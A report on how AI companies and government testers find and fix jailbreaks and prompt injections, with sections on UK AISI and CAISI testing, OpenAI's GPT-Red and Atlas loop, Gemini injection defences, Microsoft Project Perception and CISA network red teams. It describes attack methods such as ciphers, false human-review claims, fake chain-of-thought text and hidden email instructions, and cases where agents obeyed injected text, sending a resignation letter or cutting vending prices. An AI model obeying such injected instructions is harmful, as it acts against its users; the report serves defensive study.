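CAISI and UK AISI also tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access: prototypes, unprotected models, design documents, detailed content policy and a record of known weaknesses.

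Anthropic also let the testers see the classifiers' scores as they worked. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and a tester rewords a request and lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.6. The score shows the tester that the new wording is an improvement, whereas an attacker without access to the scores would see only that the request was blocked again.

One fairly simple attack, falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, could get past an early classifier, and Anthropic patched this flaw. Other attacks disguised requests with ciphers or split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. The testers also built software that took a weak jailbreak and improved it step by step until it became universal.

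One universal jailbreak encoded harmful conversations in a way that the normal detection methods missed. In response, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness rather than just blocking that particular encoding.

A company that cared only about its average repair time would have preferred the patch, because it would have closed the report sooner and the next encoding would have counted as a new report, timed separately. A redesign looks slow on that measure, even if it prevents ten later attacks. Anthropic gives no dates for either kind of fix, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was.

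Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the testers during critical phases. It believes long collaborations uncover more complex weaknesses than single evaluations do, because outsiders need time to learn a system. This is plausible, and CAISI's experience with ChatGPT Agent fits it, but Anthropic didn't compare the two approaches. By AISI's count, its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities in total.

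### How much effort a universal jailbreak takes

If repeated repair makes attacks harder, skilled attackers should need longer to succeed. UK AISI measured roughly this for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) by timing how long an expert red teamer took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An attack counted only if it made the system comply at a high rate with requests it had been trained to refuse.

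The earlier system took 10 minutes because a publicly known method worked, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new method. UK AISI puts the increase at about 40-fold and expects a novice would need far longer.

UK AISI doesn't name the two systems, so they may come from different companies, and the result can't show that one company's repairs made its own product 40 times harder to attack. UK AISI links the progress to extra layers of safeguards, real-time monitoring and more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. Only the last of these directly involves attackers and defenders working together, and the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the other two.

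More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. UK AISI thinks the main factor is how much effort a company puts into its defences, and companies do not spread that effort evenly. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, reports that recent models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others took about five hours.

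The newer figures concern cyber attacks, a different kind of misuse.

| System | Misuse tested | Effort to develop a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, earlier release (2024–25) | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed, six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Cyber | Often "within hours", with successes in every round |

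The seven-hour and six-hour figures in the table are not directly comparable. The six-hour figure is for a cyber jailbreak, and UK AISI has often found other kinds of misuse much easier to unlock than biological misuse, so it could even reflect an improvement. The testers' access may also have differed.

The GPT-5.5 case has no clear end date. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after UK AISI reported the jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

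While testing GPT-5.6, UK AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' labels. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, including some that allowed long autonomous tasks such as developing software exploits. The jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's hacking ability. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

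Four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-5.6 with comparable access for more than a month from 3 June 2026. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. UK AISI's continued success is a good reason not to treat fixing every reported problem as proof that a system is secure.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three GPT-5.6 models. The company tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated red teaming. Neither test measures how long a human expert would need to invent a new attack.

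Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Because software does the search, an attack could require a lot of computing but very little human time.

### Reports from outsiders

The closest comparison with CAISI's one-day fix is a flaw reported in the same product a few weeks later. Aurascape, a company that sells controls for business use of AI, found a way to run its own commands on the temporary computer that ChatGPT Agent uses, and reported it to OpenAI on 4 August 2025. OpenAI confirmed the flaw the same day and patched it within two weeks.

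EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, took much longer to fix. The security company Aim Security showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything. According to press accounts from June 2025, when the flaw became public, Aim reported it to Microsoft in January and the fix was completed in May. The dates are approximate, but they imply that the fix took at least several months.

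One day, two weeks and several months make a tempting case for partnership. But the three cases differ in too many other ways.

CAISI's attack could have let someone impersonate a user on other websites. The flaw Aurascape reported was confined to a short-lived machine in one user's own session and did not affect customer data. A sensible company would fix the more serious flaw first, no matter who reported it. But severity alone doesn't explain how quickly companies fix flaws, because EchoLeak was also serious and took months to fix.

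The type of fix may explain more. OpenAI might have stopped CAISI's attack by correcting one piece of conventional software. EchoLeak was a prompt injection, which is much harder to fix, and Microsoft had to protect a product built to read email and documents. Microsoft and OpenAI also have different products, engineers and release procedures.

The times are imprecise. "Within two weeks" is an upper limit, so OpenAI could have patched the flaw Aurascape reported after three days. The same-day confirmation also shows that OpenAI didn't leave the report waiting, so joint work would have saved less time.

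The companies also chose which cases to publish. OpenAI reported the one-day fix in a post about the benefits of working with governments. It gave no individual fix times for UK AISI's dozen or more reports, so readers can't tell whether any took much longer. Aurascape's timeline comes from a press release that also advertises the company's product.

A later case took more than a day to fix. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how, in June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Working closely with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the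 old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. That period included official decisions and a review of the evidence, and Anthropic doesn't say when the classifier was ready, so the 18 days don't show how long the repair took.

A company could test the effect of partnership by logging the source, severity, type of fix and dates of every finding for a year, and comparing similar findings from partners and outsiders. It is currently hard to define which jailbreaks are similar, but Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a severity scale. It would consider how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find.

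### Partnership without a legal right of access

A company that gives a tester a model without its guardrails has to trust the tester to contain it. Even UK AISI had a security incident in July 2026, when an agent in one of its evaluations submitted malicious code to a real open-source project.

The testers depend on the companies in turn. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Weekly meetings and access to early prototypes continue only as long as the developer wants them to.

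Another government can also interfere with this testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to give UK AISI their newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The companies had released all three models on 22 September, two days before Politico's story, so any UK testing that the request delayed could no longer lead to a fix before launch.

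## Software that attacks and repairs in a loop: ChatGPT Atlas, Gemini and Project Perception

Skilled red teamers are scarce, and even UK AISI's specialists can try only a limited number of attacks in a week. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have built software that attacks their own models and turns the successful attacks into training material. Microsoft sells a related system whose AI agents attack, investigate and repair a customer's computing environment. All three can shorten the time between finding a weakness and starting to fix it. The time it takes to finish the fix depends more on the kind of fix and whether a person has to approve it.

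### The Atlas loop

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In agent mode it reads pages, clicks and types for the user, often while the user is logged in to email or a bank. Any page or message the agent reads could contain a prompt injection, so OpenAI trained a language model to look for injections that work. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and each success makes similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the process:

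1. The attacker model writes a prompt injection meant to achieve a harmful goal, such as sending an email the user never asked for.
2. A simulator works out how the Atlas agent would behave if it came across the injection, and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the simulation several times before settling on a final version.
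4. OpenAI trains an updated agent against the attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently succeed.
5. The company releases the retrained agent to users.

In OpenAI's main example, an attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent opens the email, treats the instructions as genuine and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that after the December 2025 security update, the agent notices the injection and asks the user what to do. This is a single attack chosen by OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of how the agent handles a differently worded email.

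OpenAI hides the agent's full reasoning from users, so the simulator gives the attacker an advantage over outsiders much like the one UK AISI had when it could read the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI says its attacker found strategies absent from its human red-teaming campaign and outside reports. Some steered the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated attackers had only got a model to produce a forbidden phrase or take a single wrong action.

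### Fixes that still need other teams

Retraining is the easiest part to automate, because a successful attack is already close to the form model trainers need. But OpenAI says many attacks also reveal possible improvements outside the model: in monitoring, the safety instructions the model receives with each task, and the safeguards of the surrounding system. The attacker model can't make those changes.

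To prevent an attack like the resignation letter, security staff might build a monitor that flags any email unrelated to the user's request. Product engineers might make the agent ask before it sends anything, but they would have to decide how many extra clicks users will tolerate. OpenAI says its agents should already ask before certain actions, including sending email, but it doesn't say whether the agent did so in the demonstration. It also advises people to use the agent logged out when the task allows, which leaves part of the defence to the user.

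The loop can also start with a real attack. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate the technique, test its defences and train against it. OpenAI can therefore use the loop to respond to incidents as well as to test before release.

OpenAI calls this process a "rapid response loop", but its December 2025 post includes no cycle time, so the loop could take days or weeks. The post also gives no success rate from before or after the update.

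### GPT-Red: the first before-and-after figures

OpenAI published results for a larger attacker in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that trains alongside the models it attacks. The attacker earns a reward when an attack succeeds within the rules. The defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's original task, so they can't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released that month.

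In a small experiment on the value of this back-and-forth, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could try out its attacks on the defender first, and a model that kept learning. Defenders that faced the model that kept learning improved fastest and ended up the most robust on tests held back from training. The experiment isolates the effect of repetition better than Microsoft's Phi-3 result, but it covers only attempts to override a model's instructions in chat.

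GPT-5.6's results vary greatly with the difficulty of the test. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter post about the same work, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so this figure partly measures resistance to a familiar attacker.

Wallace and colleagues also ran harder tests. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They held back whole collections of tasks from training too, including all those involving coding agents. Between 11% and just under 50% of attacks succeeded in these tests. Some of those successes may be due to errors in the tests, but the rates are still far above 0.05%.

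In a third test, GPT-Red attacked the model in scenarios from a public competition on indirect prompt injection, where the malicious text sits in something the agent reads. Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. At a 4% success rate, an attacker who makes 17 independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96^17). Real attackers should do worse, because the test left out OpenAI's other safeguards and gave GPT-Red a copy of the defender to practise on.

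The loop has made one class of attack much less effective over several releases. In a "fake chain-of-thought" attack, the malicious text imitates the model's private reasoning, so the model continues as if that reasoning had already led it to obey. An early version of GPT-Red found the technique, which worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of these figures measures the time to mitigate an attack. The closest is OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many failures on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test as the company's best model from four months earlier. Those four months are the gap between two releases, and OpenAI doesn't say when GPT-Red found a particular attack or when users first had a model that resisted it. If a fix has to wait for the next major model, the release schedule may affect the time to mitigate more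 than how quickly GPT-Red finds attacks.

OpenAI also checked for side effects. It reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not decline and that the model did not become safer simply by refusing legitimate requests. The post gives no refusal rates, so readers can't compare GPT-5.6's refusals with those of Phi-3, which refused too many safe prompts.

GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine in OpenAI's office. An AI agent from another company, Andon Labs, ran the machine, took orders over Slack and set prices. GPT-Red practised in a simulation, then sent the real agent a message with faked details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. This got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The attack was automatic, but the repair depended on OpenAI disclosing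 the weaknesses, and the new safeguards were still being tested when it published its post. Retraining may not be the best fix here, since a few lines of conventional code could check who sent a message.

### Gemini: when the attacker adapts to the fix

Google DeepMind published more detailed results a year earlier in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested whether a malicious email or calendar entry could make Gemini send an attacker the user's private information, such as a passport number. The users and passport numbers were invented. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one automated method succeeded more than 70% of the time in every scenario, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to create.

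The attacks used three main methods. In *Actor-Critic*, one model writes an injection and another suggests improvements, guided by the estimated probability that the target model will obey. *Beam Search* adds random text to a plain request and keeps the additions that raise that probability. *Tree of Attacks with Pruning* (TAP) develops many variants and drops the weak ones, using only the target's answers that an outsider could see.

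A fourth method expanded the successful attacks into thousands of training examples. To produce a safe response for each, the researchers added a warning to the prompt and kept only the answers in which Gemini ignored the attacker and completed the user's task. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning. Then they ran the attack methods again from scratch on the new model. The table shows how often the best injection from each method succeeded.

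| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average fall in percentage points across the six pairs. Much of that fall comes from Beam Search, which produces random text unlike anything a person would write. Without Beam Search, the average fall is about 29 points. TAP remained almost as effective in the calendar scenario.

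When the researchers replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections built for an older model, Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had relied on this test alone. Both models are now well out of date, but any team that closes a finding by rerunning the original attack has the same problem.

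The simplest and most effective fix in the calendar scenario was an instruction not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text. It cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same instruction had limited TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, before the adversarial training. Most of the protection in this scenario therefore came from a short piece of text that a product team could add without waiting for the model to be retrained.

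The warning could stop an assistant from doing something the user wants, such as giving a passport number to an airline, so someone on the product side has to decide when that is allowed. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning may work less well against longer attacks than in their simple tests, where the attacker needs only one extra action. They recommend several layers of defence, including controls outside the model.

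### Shared blind spots

An automated loop can only train a model against attacks that the attacker finds and the scoring system recognises. If the attacker and defender come from the same family of models, they may miss the same attacks. The attacker's success rate will still fall as the defender learns to resist the others.

OpenAI saw a mild form of this in its early experiments, where an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues responded by adding many defenders with different strengths. In a trial with nine, attacks that worked on one model often failed on others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. But GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's past models, so it could still miss a weakness shared by the whole family.

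The rules of the exercise create other gaps. GPT-Red could change only one tool response, such as a single search result, or a set of less important files, so it could not try an attack that splits its instructions between an email and a calendar invitation. It also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem at Google DeepMind, where the same attack methods produced both the training data and the tests.

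Scoring can also go wrong in the opposite direction, by rewarding attacks that do no harm. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the defender was told never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. If nobody notices the error, training could teach a model to avoid fulfilling a reasonable request.

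It is hard to judge how serious the blind spots are. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, against 13% for human red teamers, so people clearly have blind spots too. But part of the gap comes from access to the defender. GPT-5.5, without any special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and did much better once it could test its attempts on the defender. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

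Some evidence supports that caution. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, even though GPT-Red had helped to train the model. Jailbreaks are one of the areas in which GPT-Red had less practice, so this probably reflects thin coverage more than a deep flaw shared by attacker and defender, though the result is the same for users. Developers could roughly measure what the loop misses by waiting until the automated attacker has almost stopped succeeding, then giving outside experts, or an attacker built on another company's model, a fixed number of hours to find flaws in the same system.

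### Project Perception: agents that repair a customer's systems

Microsoft's Project Perception applies the loop to a customer's whole computing environment. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* lists user identities, devices, applications, data, cloud services and AI systems as the parts the project covers. Much of what it repairs will be ordinary software and settings, so its results would be poor evidence about how fast anyone can retrain a model.

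Red agents look for ways in, blue agents investigate and decide which findings matter, and green agents make the repairs. Green, an addition to the usual colours, takes over work that a human blue team or a product team would otherwise do. Google's comparable product, AI Threat Defense, also uses red, blue and green agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* dates it to May 2026.

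Microsoft's first demonstrations covered only web applications, according to Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right*. Blue agents gathered information about current threats and passed it to red agents, which scanned the application for weaknesses. Blue agents then ranked the possible attacks and wrote new alerts. Finally, green agents drafted a repair and submitted it as a pull request, a proposed change that a developer can review before accepting.

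Microsoft (2026) argues for automation on the basis of how fast attacks have become. It compares a phishing campaign that took about fourteen days with similar, more recent activity that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. Two campaigns picked by a vendor don't establish a trend. Still, a team that needs ten days to write a report can't do much about an attack that ends within hours.

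Microsoft's Project Perception entered public preview on 3 August 2026. On the product page, Microsoft promises that a finding will become a fix "without a hand-off at every step" and that people will approve every high-impact action. Both can be true, but each approval is still a handoff, and it comes where a mistake would do the most damage.

Suppose a red agent finds that an old account has far more access to the payroll database than it seems to need. A blue agent marks this as urgent because the database contains bank details, and a green agent proposes removing the access. Once the access is removed, the red agent tries again and fails, and the finding is closed within the hour. At the end of the month, nobody gets paid, because the payroll software used that account once a month. The retest showed that the attack no longer worked, but only someone in finance could have foreseen that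 removing the access would stop payroll.

In this example, automation removes the wait for a report, for triage and for a retest, but it doesn't show what a repair might break or settle who is responsible if something breaks. *Microsoft's Project Perception makes a statement on Agentic AI defense*, a blog post by the technology reseller WWT, advises customers to decide, before they use the system widely, who answers for an agent's actions and which actions need approval.

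### Evidence and permissions

United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026) credits Microsoft for the controls it has documented. Each agent has its own identity and permissions. A record of each session shows what the agents did and who approved it, and a user can reject a recommendation, suggest an alternative or stop the session. As of August, Microsoft had not yet proven that the system performs well in real organisations, that the controls hold up at scale, or that the cost is predictable. The preview was only days old, so Microsoft had no track record to publish.

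Two of the university's questions concern repair. One is how a customer can undo a wrong change, which would decide whether the payroll failure lasts an hour or a week. The other is whether an organisation can enforce separation of duties, so that whoever sets an agent's permissions doesn't also approve its actions.

The most prominent number from Project Perception's launch was a score of 96% on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) points out that the score belongs to MDASH, a separate Microsoft system that looks for flaws in code. The test also counts any input that crashes the tested program as a success. An agent could score very well and still be bad at judging which flaws matter or at repairing them without breaking something else.

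By November the product was called Microsoft Perception. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) lists four blue agents and a Recon Agent as generally available, while a feature called vulnerability shielding remained in preview. The list of available agents includes no green agent. Microsoft may be moving more cautiously with agents that change a customer's systems than with those that only inspect them and give advice, which would be sensible.

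The agents could also become targets. A security agent has to read emails, logs and other material that an attacker may have written, and it may have permission to change settings or shut down accounts. The same weakness made the resignation letter possible, but here the system has more power. According to TechRepublic, Microsoft itself has warned that an attacker can tamper with a tool's description so that an authorised agent discloses data or takes actions its owner never intended. Forrester recommends giving each agent only the access it needs for its own task, partly because one agent's mistake can spread to the others. For example, a red agent that maps the network doesn't need a green agent's ability to change it.

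Human approval limits the damage, but only if the reviewer has time to think. If the agents propose 40 significant changes a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes, reviewing them all would take ten hours. A single reviewer working eight hours a day would fall eight changes behind every day, and after 20 working days 160 repairs would be waiting. The reviewer could keep up by spending 12 minutes on each change, but cutting reviews to two minutes would leave little protection. TechRepublic suggests that customers testing the product record how long reviews take and what share of recommendations need correction. If they also record when each finding, proposal, approval and working repair occurred, they can see whether the agents have shortened the response or only moved the delay to human review.

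## Three US organisations under test: joint work, silos and response time

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team tests on ordinary computer networks, not on AI models. (CAISI, which tests AI, is a different body.) CISA's published accounts describe in unusual detail how the defenders were organised, including who noticed an attack, whom they told and who had the authority to stop it. AI companies rarely publish anything comparable.

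In a 2023 test, CISA secretly attacked a federal agency for about five months, then spent three months working with the agency's defenders. In a later pair of tests, which it described in August 2026, it attacked two organisations at the same time with similar methods. One isolated the first compromised machines within minutes, and the other never noticed the attack.

### Five months inside a federal agency

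CISA has legal authority to test federal agencies with or without telling them first. In its SILENTSHIELD tests, a red team imitates a foreign government's hackers for months, then works with the defenders on what went wrong. The European rules for large financial firms set out the same order. CISA (2024) coordinated with the agency it tested in 2023 and published its account the following July, without naming the agency.

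The red team took full control of the agency's Windows network and a separate group of servers, then broke into a partner organisation. After that, it tried to get detected by switching to a wider range of tools, including some typical of less skilled attackers, and leaving the system logs in place so the defenders could find evidence. A bug in the red team's software also sent 8 gigabytes of traffic across the network in one afternoon, but the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual.

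CISA told the agency's SOC about the test after five months. By then the agency had not asked whether any suspicious activity was part of an authorised test (a check called deconfliction), and it did not seem to be investigating.

CISA's conclusion that the defenders detected nothing during the covert phase needs some qualification. Security software quarantined several of the red team's tools, including the program from the first phishing email, but reading those alerts was not always part of the defenders' daily routine. System administrators also noticed odd behaviour on the servers and looked into it for weeks, apparently during the covert phase, without the SOC knowing.

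This makes the time to detect hard to define. A program raised an alert about part of the attack early on, but the people responsible for responding found out only after five months, and only because the attackers told them.

The agency also lost evidence because of the delay. It kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so by the fifth month the records from the first two or three months would normally have been gone. The security software kept quarantined files for 30 days.

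### A patch that took more than two weeks

The red team first got in through a web server with a known flaw. The agency had failed to apply the available patch for three months. Once inside, the red team promptly warned the agency's trusted agents, the few insiders who know about a test and keep it secret. The agency still took more than two weeks to install the patch.

That is the time to mitigate, and none of it was spent developing a fix, because the software's maker already had one, while an AI company whose model obeys hidden instructions usually has no patch ready to apply. CISA doesn't explain the delay. Secrecy may have contributed, since the trusted agents could ask for an urgent patch but could hardly tell the administrators that a red team was already inside.

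About two weeks after the break-in, code for exploiting the flaw appeared in a popular public hacking toolkit. Because of the warning, the agency had roughly two weeks to fix the flaw before attackers could use that code, but it seems not to have done so in time. CISA also found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw, though its account doesn't make clear whether this happened at the agency.

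The patch closed the entry point but did not remove the red team, which had already used it. According to CISA, a thorough investigation of the affected servers would have turned up traces of the red team and should have led to a full incident response. The agency being tested did not carry out that investigation, and the red team stayed in the network for months. A manager who tracked only time to mitigate would still have recorded a slow but successful repair.

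### Weekly meetings, with some answers withheld

During the three months of joint work, the red team met every week with the agency's senior technical staff, SOC and system administrators. It explained why the existing detection rules had missed parts of the attack and proposed better ones. It also told the defenders which unusual events it had not caused, because these might indicate a fault or a real intruder.

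But CISA withheld the specific traces of its attack, such as the names of the machines and files involved and the internet addresses its software contacted. It wanted the agency to develop and test its own ways of detecting an intruder. In SCYTHE's exercises, by contrast, the red team gives the defenders such details as it attacks.

The defenders had earlier found one of the red team's programs and written rules to recognise its behaviour. The rules uncovered several similar programs but missed the red team's six other remote-control systems. The defenders were also used to catching internal red teams with familiar habits, and an attacker with different habits got past nearly all their detections.

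CISA's red team helped the agency's defenders combine alerts, email records, copies of computer memory and other evidence to work out how far the attack had spread. If CISA had only handed over a list of files and addresses, the agency could have removed every item and been no better prepared for the next attacker. The red team also encouraged the defenders to look for suspicious behaviour in general. For example, a rule might flag any new background service instead of one program that attackers often use to create such services.

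Withholding the details slows the work, but CISA could accept this delay because the intruder was its own red team. Engineers who need to repair a particular flaw are better off with everything the attackers know, as OpenAI's were when CAISI reported its attack on ChatGPT Agent. A red team could also do both by sharing most of its traces at once and holding back a few to check whether the defenders can find them unaided.

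### What the joint work improved

CISA reports that the weekly discussions led to "measurable improvements in response times for known techniques" and to new detections that uncovered methods the defenders had not known about. It published no figures for either result, so it is unclear how much response times improved.

There may also have been no earlier response time to compare with, because the SOC does not seem to have responded to the covert attack at all. The improvement applies to known techniques, but the joint work was mainly meant to help the agency catch unfamiliar ones.

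The test had no comparison group, such as a similar agency that received a written report but no weekly meetings. By the time of the joint work, the defenders knew a red team was in their network, which makes any exercise easier. CISA was also evaluating its own programme.

Even a large improvement would not show which part of the work caused it. One change made rapid response to alerts part of the defenders' daily routine, after which the SOC spotted new attempts to move between machines. A manager could have ordered that routine without help from a red team. The new detections probably depended more on the red team, which knew exactly what the old rules had missed.

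The meetings also brought the SOC, the administrators and senior staff together every week. These groups had shared little before, so the agency may have gained as much from their talking to each other as from talking to the red team. CISA could test this by having some agencies hold weekly meetings among their own staff and others hold the same meetings with a red team.

The agency did make lasting repairs. It removed more than 30% of its service accounts, which programs use to sign in to other systems, because it no longer needed them. It rebuilt whole clusters of servers from scratch and introduced ways to detect unusual connections from its servers to the internet. It was still planning improvements to its identity management system when CISA published its account. CISA calls the agency's response prompt but gives no dates for these repairs.

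### Separate teams and split responsibility

The agency's technical staff worked in decentralised teams that used different tools, and the SOC could not change detection rules quickly because it had to go through several of those teams. Responsibility for individual tools was also split. For instance, several groups shared control of Sysmon, a Microsoft program that records activity on Windows computers.

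Requiring several groups to approve a change in turn can cancel out much of the benefit of joint work. A red team and a SOC might write a good detection rule in an afternoon, but if three groups have to approve it in turn and each considers changes once a week, the rule could take three weeks to reach the network. More meetings with the red team wouldn't shorten that wait unless someone present could approve the change.

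Split responsibility also left gaps. The defenders did not monitor one common route that an intruder's software can use to communicate with the outside, because they believed their parent organisation was monitoring it.

The administrators' investigation had a similar problem. The red team watched them search for files and record network traffic, then moved its software to a new location and carried on. The SOC knew nothing about the investigation. The agency's forensics team wrote a report on the original break-in that covered only the vulnerable servers and left out what the administrators had found. CISA thinks the report should have treated the administrators' suspicions as evidence that the attack was spreading, especially because the agency had already confirmed breaches on neighbouring machines.

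Staff would have needed a safer channel to communicate better, because they discussed their investigations through accounts on the network that the red team controlled. Sharing more information that way could have helped the attackers. CISA advises defenders to discuss suspected incidents outside any network that an intruder may have entered.

CISA recommends cross-training, joint projects and shared collaboration software to break down the silos. These should help people find the right colleague, but they don't give the SOC the authority to change a rule. An agency would have to decide separately which changes its SOC can make alone and how quickly other teams must respond to requests for the rest.

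### A Tale of Two SOCs

On 25 August 2026 CISA published "A Tale of Two SOCs", advisory AA26-237A, about two organisations it had tested simultaneously. CISA doesn't name them and calls them Organisation A and Organisation B. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that organisations request such tests voluntarily.

| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
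| Sector | Government services and facilities | Water and wastewater |
| Machines first compromised | Four workstations | Three workstations |
| Severity of the alerts | Low and medium | Medium |
| Defenders' response | Did not detect the intrusion | Isolated the machines after about 2, 10 and 20 minutes |
| How the test continued | The red team kept its original access | Insiders gave the red team new access |
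| Eventual result | Full control of the network, plus access to sensitive business systems and cloud resources | The same |

At Organisation B, three employees clicked malicious links. Each click led to a medium-severity alert, and the SOC isolated the workstation, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Paganini (2026) writes in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that staff then investigated, coordinated with engineers and reinstalled the machines' software before returning them to their users. Even the slowest isolation took less than a quarter of the 85 minutes that Microsoft gives for a recent phishing campaign.

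At Organisation A, the red team had so little trouble that it read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed the intrusion. Nobody had, and Paganini reports that the organisation learned of the breach only when CISA told it afterwards.

### Why Organisation A ignored the alerts

Organisation A's software raised alerts about the attack, at about the same severity as Organisation B's. The analysts also received thousands of false alarms from normal business activity, many of them rated more severe.

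This can hide an attack. Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive each day, half rated high and half medium, and the analysts have time to check 400. If they start with the most severe, they never reach a medium one. Hiring a quarter more analysts wouldn't change that, because the larger team would only have time for the 500 high-severity alerts. But if the organisation filtered out 400 false alarms from the high group, the original staff could check the remaining 100 and 300 medium ones.

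CISA recommends this kind of filtering, which requires an organisation to know what its normal activity looks like. WaterISAC, the water industry's group for sharing security information, makes the same point in *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). It attributes Organisation B's success to knowing what was normal and letting defenders act fast, rather than to a bigger budget. However, WaterISAC gives no budget figures and has an interest in good news about a water utility.

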